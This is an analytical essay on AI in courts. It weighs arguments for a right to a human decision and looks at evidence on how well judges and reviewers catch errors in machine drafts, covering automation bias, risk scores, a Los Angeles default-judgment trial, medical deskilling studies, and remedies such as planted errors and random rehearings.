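Aziz Huq, an American law professor, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several possible grounds for one, including accuracy, the chance to take part, the need for reasons and individual treatment, and finds that none of them justifies it. Human decision-makers make mistakes, give poor reasons and rely on stereotypes. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system in court if it is inaccurate, discriminatory or fails to protect their privacy.

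The accuracy argument against the right is that a machine may make fewer mistakes. Suppose human referees decide 1,000 benefit appeals and get 80 wrong, while a machine would get 50 wrong. Insisting on referees would mean 30 more wrong decisions, some of which would leave people unable to pay their rent. Anyone who defends the right has to explain what those people gain from having a human decide.

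As with Nevada's 90 per cent target, a good average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group, such as claimants who use sign language. Huq's alternative could address this if courts required separate tests for such groups, but a small group may have too few cases to measure its error rate reliably, and some combinations of facts will occur only once.

Calibration itself is also difficult for some decisions. If a system predicts which defendants will miss their court dates, officials can later count who did, but no later event shows whether three weeks was a "reasonable time" to complain about a menu. Someone, usually another lawyer, has to judge that ruling, and lawyers disagree. Huq was writing before courts began using large language models, which can answer arguments and write reasons. Those abilities weaken some of the older objections to machine decisions, but the models produce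 the kind of output that is hardest to calibrate.

Another reply appeals to dignity. A judge lives under the same law as the people before her and could be sued, evicted or separated from a child, while a machine faces none of these risks. She can therefore understand what an order will mean for them. The argument is strong for prison sentences or child custody and fairly weak for a dispute over 2,000 badly printed menus. Even in serious cases, people differ. Vos told his Durham audience that some people may prefer machines to make emotional decisions about their lives, because it takes the emotion out, though he once thought nobody would accept this. That suggests giving people a choice instead of requiring a human judge in every case.

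Supporters of the right also point to accountability, since a judge signs her ruling, has to defend it in writing and can lose her post for serious misconduct. But American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, and the officials behind Robodebt kept the scheme running for years. A machine's owner could be more accountable than either if the law made the owner publish error rates and gave someone the power to switch the system off. Accountability therefore requires an identifiable person or body to answer for the decisions, but it doesn't require a person to make each one.

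The chance to be heard is harder to replace. In experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, a hearing before an AI judge narrowed the gap in perceived fairness, so part of the value of being heard may lie in the procedure. But a litigant also needs to be able to raise something nobody anticipated. The cook in Reno may say that the hospital had no phone signal until the evening, and a person can see why that matters even if no form has a box for it. A good language model may also identify its relevance. If it doesn't, she needs someone who can listen to her and has the authority to change the result.

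This last argument supports a right to reach a human more than a right to have a human decide from the start. The right to reach a human would also cost less. If a machine decided 10,000 small claims and 5 per cent of the losers asked for a person, judges would have to reconsider 500 cases instead of deciding 10,000. Most of those 500 would be people who understood the ruling and knew they could object, so a court would still need to check some of the other 9,500 cases.

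## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Officials in Nevada, Brazil and Los Angeles say that a person checks the machine's work. How much this protects the parties depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer introduces an error into a correct draft. Courts rarely publish these figures, but hypothetical numbers can show how they interact.

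Suppose a system drafts 1,000 rulings and 50 of them (5 per cent) reach the wrong result. If the judge corrects 20 of those (40 per cent), 30 remain. If she also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 950 correct drafts, she adds 19 errors, bringing the total to 49. At ten minutes a draft, her review takes about 167 hours and leaves one fewer wrong ruling than if nobody had checked.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Share of those caught | Correct drafts wrongly changed | Wrong rulings signed |
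|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | None | 30 |
| 50 | 80% | None | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 20 | 40% | None | 12 |
| 20 | 10% | None | 18 |

Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors when the machine is more accurate. A judge who reviews sixty drafts a day receives about three wrong ones if the error rate is 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent she receives one every three or four days, so nearly all her checks find nothing. The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

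The parties can still gain from a more accurate machine when the judge catches a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent and the catch rate to 10 per cent, she signs 18 wrong rulings in every 1,000 instead of 30. But if the catch rate fell from 70 to 20 per cent with the same new machine, she would sign 16 wrong rulings instead of 15.

### Policies that assume people can check

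Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to check the algorithms reliably, but he found little evidence that they can. In most of the research he reviewed, they could not.

Green describes two kinds of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, she follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. In the menu case, a judge makes an omission error if she never asks about the telephone call because the draft doesn't mention it. She makes a commission error if she has the phone record in front of her and still signs a draft that says the owner complained too late.

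The usual remedies did not work well in the studies Green cites. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. There are exceptions, such as an evaluation he mentions in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green also thinks that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and then to blame front-line staff for its mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, lets judges use a risk score called COMPAS to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if scores may only confirm what judges would have done anyway, there is no reason to use them, and if they are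 supposed to improve sentences, they have to change some. This objection applies less to draft rulings, which can save a judge hours of writing without changing her result.

### Judges who ignore the score

Risk scores offer the best evidence of how judges treat a machine's advice in real cases. A score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another offence, and often comes with a recommendation to release or detain. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, which pushes up detention rates. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) point out that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

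Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges responded to the scores but systematically deviated from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For instance, a judge might be lenient with a 19-year-old because of his age, even though his age raises his risk score. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, contrary to fears of growing reliance.

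In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues varied whether a judge received a tool's recommendations before deciding on cash bail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them worse, although newer language models might do better. So the judge's departures from the tool were useful on the whole, at least by this measure.

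Reviewers who can override a machine to correct its bias can also add their own. The Intercept (2020) reports research finding that Kentucky judges who saw a "moderate" risk score were more likely to override it and set cash bail when the defendant was Black than when he was white.

The wording of the advice matters too. Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976 and added explicit recommendations much later, which let the economist Alex Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a recommendation may change what a judge stands to gain or lose from a decision. If she follows official advice to release someone who then commits a crime, she can point to that advice, so she might follow a recommendation that she doesn't find persuasive.

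*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice. These findings offer only limited reassurance that judges won't defer to machines when reviewing draft rulings.

### Why a draft is harder to reject

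A judge who sets bail has to make a decision with or without a risk score, and departing from the score may take no more than ticking a different box. If she rejects a draft ruling, she has to write another one. The score is only a number, so she needs her own reasons whether or not she follows it, but a draft ruling comes with reasons she could adopt. The draft can also leave out the weakest point in its reasoning, which makes that point harder for her to notice.

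The pressure on judges also differs from case to case. A bail judge may fear the headlines if a defendant she released commits a serious crime, which gives her a reason to override advice to release. A dispute over a café owner's menus won't make the news, so the main pressure on the judge is her workload, which gives her a reason to sign the machine's proposed decision.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, describes a study in which anchoring and framing influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor because it looks like a lawyer's work. This is plausible, but Martin does not measure the effect.

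Judges who are short of time commonly sign orders drafted by lawyers, and did so long before language models. In a Georgia divorce, the court issued an order drafted by the husband's lawyer, which relied partly on two fictitious cases to deny the wife's petition. The ruling was later set aside, according to a repost of *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The judge had good reason to be wary of a draft from one side's lawyer, and would presumably have been less suspicious of one from the court's own system.

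### A test on default judgments

A more direct test of people checking a language model's work comes from Los Angeles. Staff at the Superior Court there review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. As with Estonia's payment orders, the defendant has usually not responded, but California requires companies that buy debts to supply evidence. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

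Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented any judgment. In 10 per cent, the court should have reduced the amount. People made these errors under time pressure and without AI, and any fair test of a machine has to compare its errors with theirs.

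The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relies on so that the reviewer can check them. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned to use the assistant were, on average, 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and about a quarter faster than the others.

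| Result over 204 reviews in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caught defects that should stop the judgment (11 cases) | 73% | 82% |
| Wrongly rejected cases without such a defect | 18% | 9% |
| Caught requests that exceeded the original claim (18 cases) | 61% | 94% |
| Caught problems with the debtor's address (19 cases) | 68% | 63% |

In the first row, people caught nine defects instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second row, wrongful rejections fell from about 35 to about 17 out of 193 cases. On these serious defects, the assistant helped mainly by stopping people from rejecting sound cases, the error that nearly cancelled out the benefit of review in the example of 1,000 rulings.

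Worledge and colleagues also checked whether students relied too much on the assistant. Students caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from following correct advice. The assistant alone was right 93 per cent of the time about whether a request exceeded the original claim, and students who used it were right 91 per cent of the time, so their corrections slightly lowered accuracy on that question.

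This is encouraging evidence for a tool that helps a person check documents, but weaker evidence for draft rulings in disputed cases. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff get, and most of the questions had an answer on some page of the file. A tool can highlight the date of a last payment, but no passage proves that three weeks was a reasonable time to complain about a menu. The students were also new to the work and knew that researchers were watching. A court attorney who has handled thousands of cases may check less carefully.

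The form of AI assistance seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue more generally that screen design shapes how judges use a model's output. A summary can leave out the telephone record, which a judge would still see in a highlighted original.

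The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan involved many more people, all of them working judges, but Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how many of the tool's errors the judges caught.

### Loss of skill

Even a careful reviewer may get worse at catching errors over time. Lord Sales fears that judges who stop researching and writing will lose the ability to tell when a machine is wrong. The best measurements of this loss of skill come from medicine.

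Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after they began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

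The fall is large, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study compared two periods of about three months without a control group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and tired doctors might have missed more growths even without it.

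A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
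|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Together, the two studies do not settle whether a few months of AI use weakens a trained doctor's ability to spot abnormalities.

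The problem could be worse in judging than in colonoscopy. A doctor with AI still performs the whole examination, whereas a judge who receives drafts may stop writing altogether. She may also never learn that she overlooked a witness, while a laboratory can confirm what a doctor removed. Neither study covers people who learned the job with AI from the start, the group Sales worries about most. But judges who keep hearing witnesses would still practise a large part of their work.

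A court could measure how each judge's skills change by testing her every year on a few files without AI. Deciding some real cases without AI would also keep her in practice. If she did this with one case in ten, and writing a ruling took two hours longer than reviewing a draft, she would spend an extra 200 hours per 1,000 cases.

### What each remedy would find

European law will require the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but telling people to be alert is the kind of remedy that failed in the studies Green reviewed. Other remedies change the reviewer's task or let someone else check her work.

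| Remedy | Errors it could find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge records a result before seeing the draft | Results that conflict with her own view | Reading the file first |
| Planted errors | Careless review | Preparing false drafts and keeping them from the parties |
| Random full rehearing | Errors that the system and the reviewer both missed | A second judge's time |
| Published override rates | Reviewers who change almost nothing | Very little |
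| Disclosure of the draft to the parties | Missing or misread evidence | A round of comments in each case |
| Fresh appeal to a human | Errors that losers notice and contest | A second decision in each appeal |

Recording a result before reading the system's draft should reduce the draft's influence on the judge. This takes little extra time after a hearing, as in Nevada, because she has just listened to the witnesses. It takes much longer in cases decided on paper. If each file takes 40 minutes to read, 1,000 cases need 667 hours, compared with 167 hours for a ten-minute check of each draft. The court would then save only the time spent on writing. A judge who misunderstands the law in the same way as the system would also notice no conflict between her result and the draft.

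A court could measure how often a judge catches the machine's errors by slipping drafts with known mistakes in among the real ones and counting how many she corrects. Ten planted errors are too few, because if she catches four, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. With 100 planted errors and 40 caught, the range narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent, so a small court would have to pool its results with others. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. An invented precedent is easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, but a missing phone record is hard to plant and hard to catch. The exercise might also raise the catch rate, because reviewers would know that some drafts contained planted errors.

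Override rates are easy to publish, but they can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a judge who corrects 20 of them and spoils 19 good ones overrides 3.9 per cent of the drafts and signs 49 wrong rulings. A judge who corrects 39 and spoils none has the same override rate but signs only 11 wrong rulings. Green cautions against treating frequent overrides as proof of good oversight, since people often override correct advice. The rate is most useful as a warning sign when it falls close to zero or differs sharply between judges with similar cases.

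A court can test whether its judges catch the machine's errors by having another judge decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the draft or the first ruling. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3 per cent of signed rulings are wrong, 20 rehearings have a 54 per cent chance of finding no errors at all. Two hundred rehearings would reveal about six errors and, at two hours each, take 400 hours. Judges also disagree with one another in close cases, so the court should rehear some rulings made without AI and compare the two rates of disagreement.

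The parties can find errors that no reviewer would, because they know their own evidence. The café owner would see at once that a draft had left out her telephone call. But parties can correct a draft only if they read it and reply, and in Los Angeles only about 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond at all. A fresh appeal, likewise, helps only those who ask for one. If one in ten people with a wrong ruling appealed, and all of them won, a court that had signed 30 wrong rulings would correct three. The appeal judge would also need to read the file before reading the machine's draft, or the draft could influence her as it did the first judge.

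Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before using an algorithm. Courts could collect much of that evidence on closed cases, where a missed error harms nobody. The requirement would slow the adoption of useful tools, and an overloaded court might object that its litigants are waiting. But a test can be quick, as in the Los Angeles experiment, which needed only 66 students and four hours.

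A court that knew its catch rate would still have to decide how to use its judges' time. In eight hours a judge can skim sixty draft rulings or read twelve case files in full. Suppose three of the sixty drafts are wrong, skimming catches 40 per cent of errors and full reading catches 90 per cent. Skimming all sixty would catch 1.2 errors a day on average, while reading twelve at random would catch about half an error. If the system could flag the twelve riskiest drafts, and two of the three errors were among them, reading those twelve would catch 1.8. But the court would then issue the other 48 rulings unread, and it would need to rehear a random sample of them to find out whether the system had flagged the right cases.
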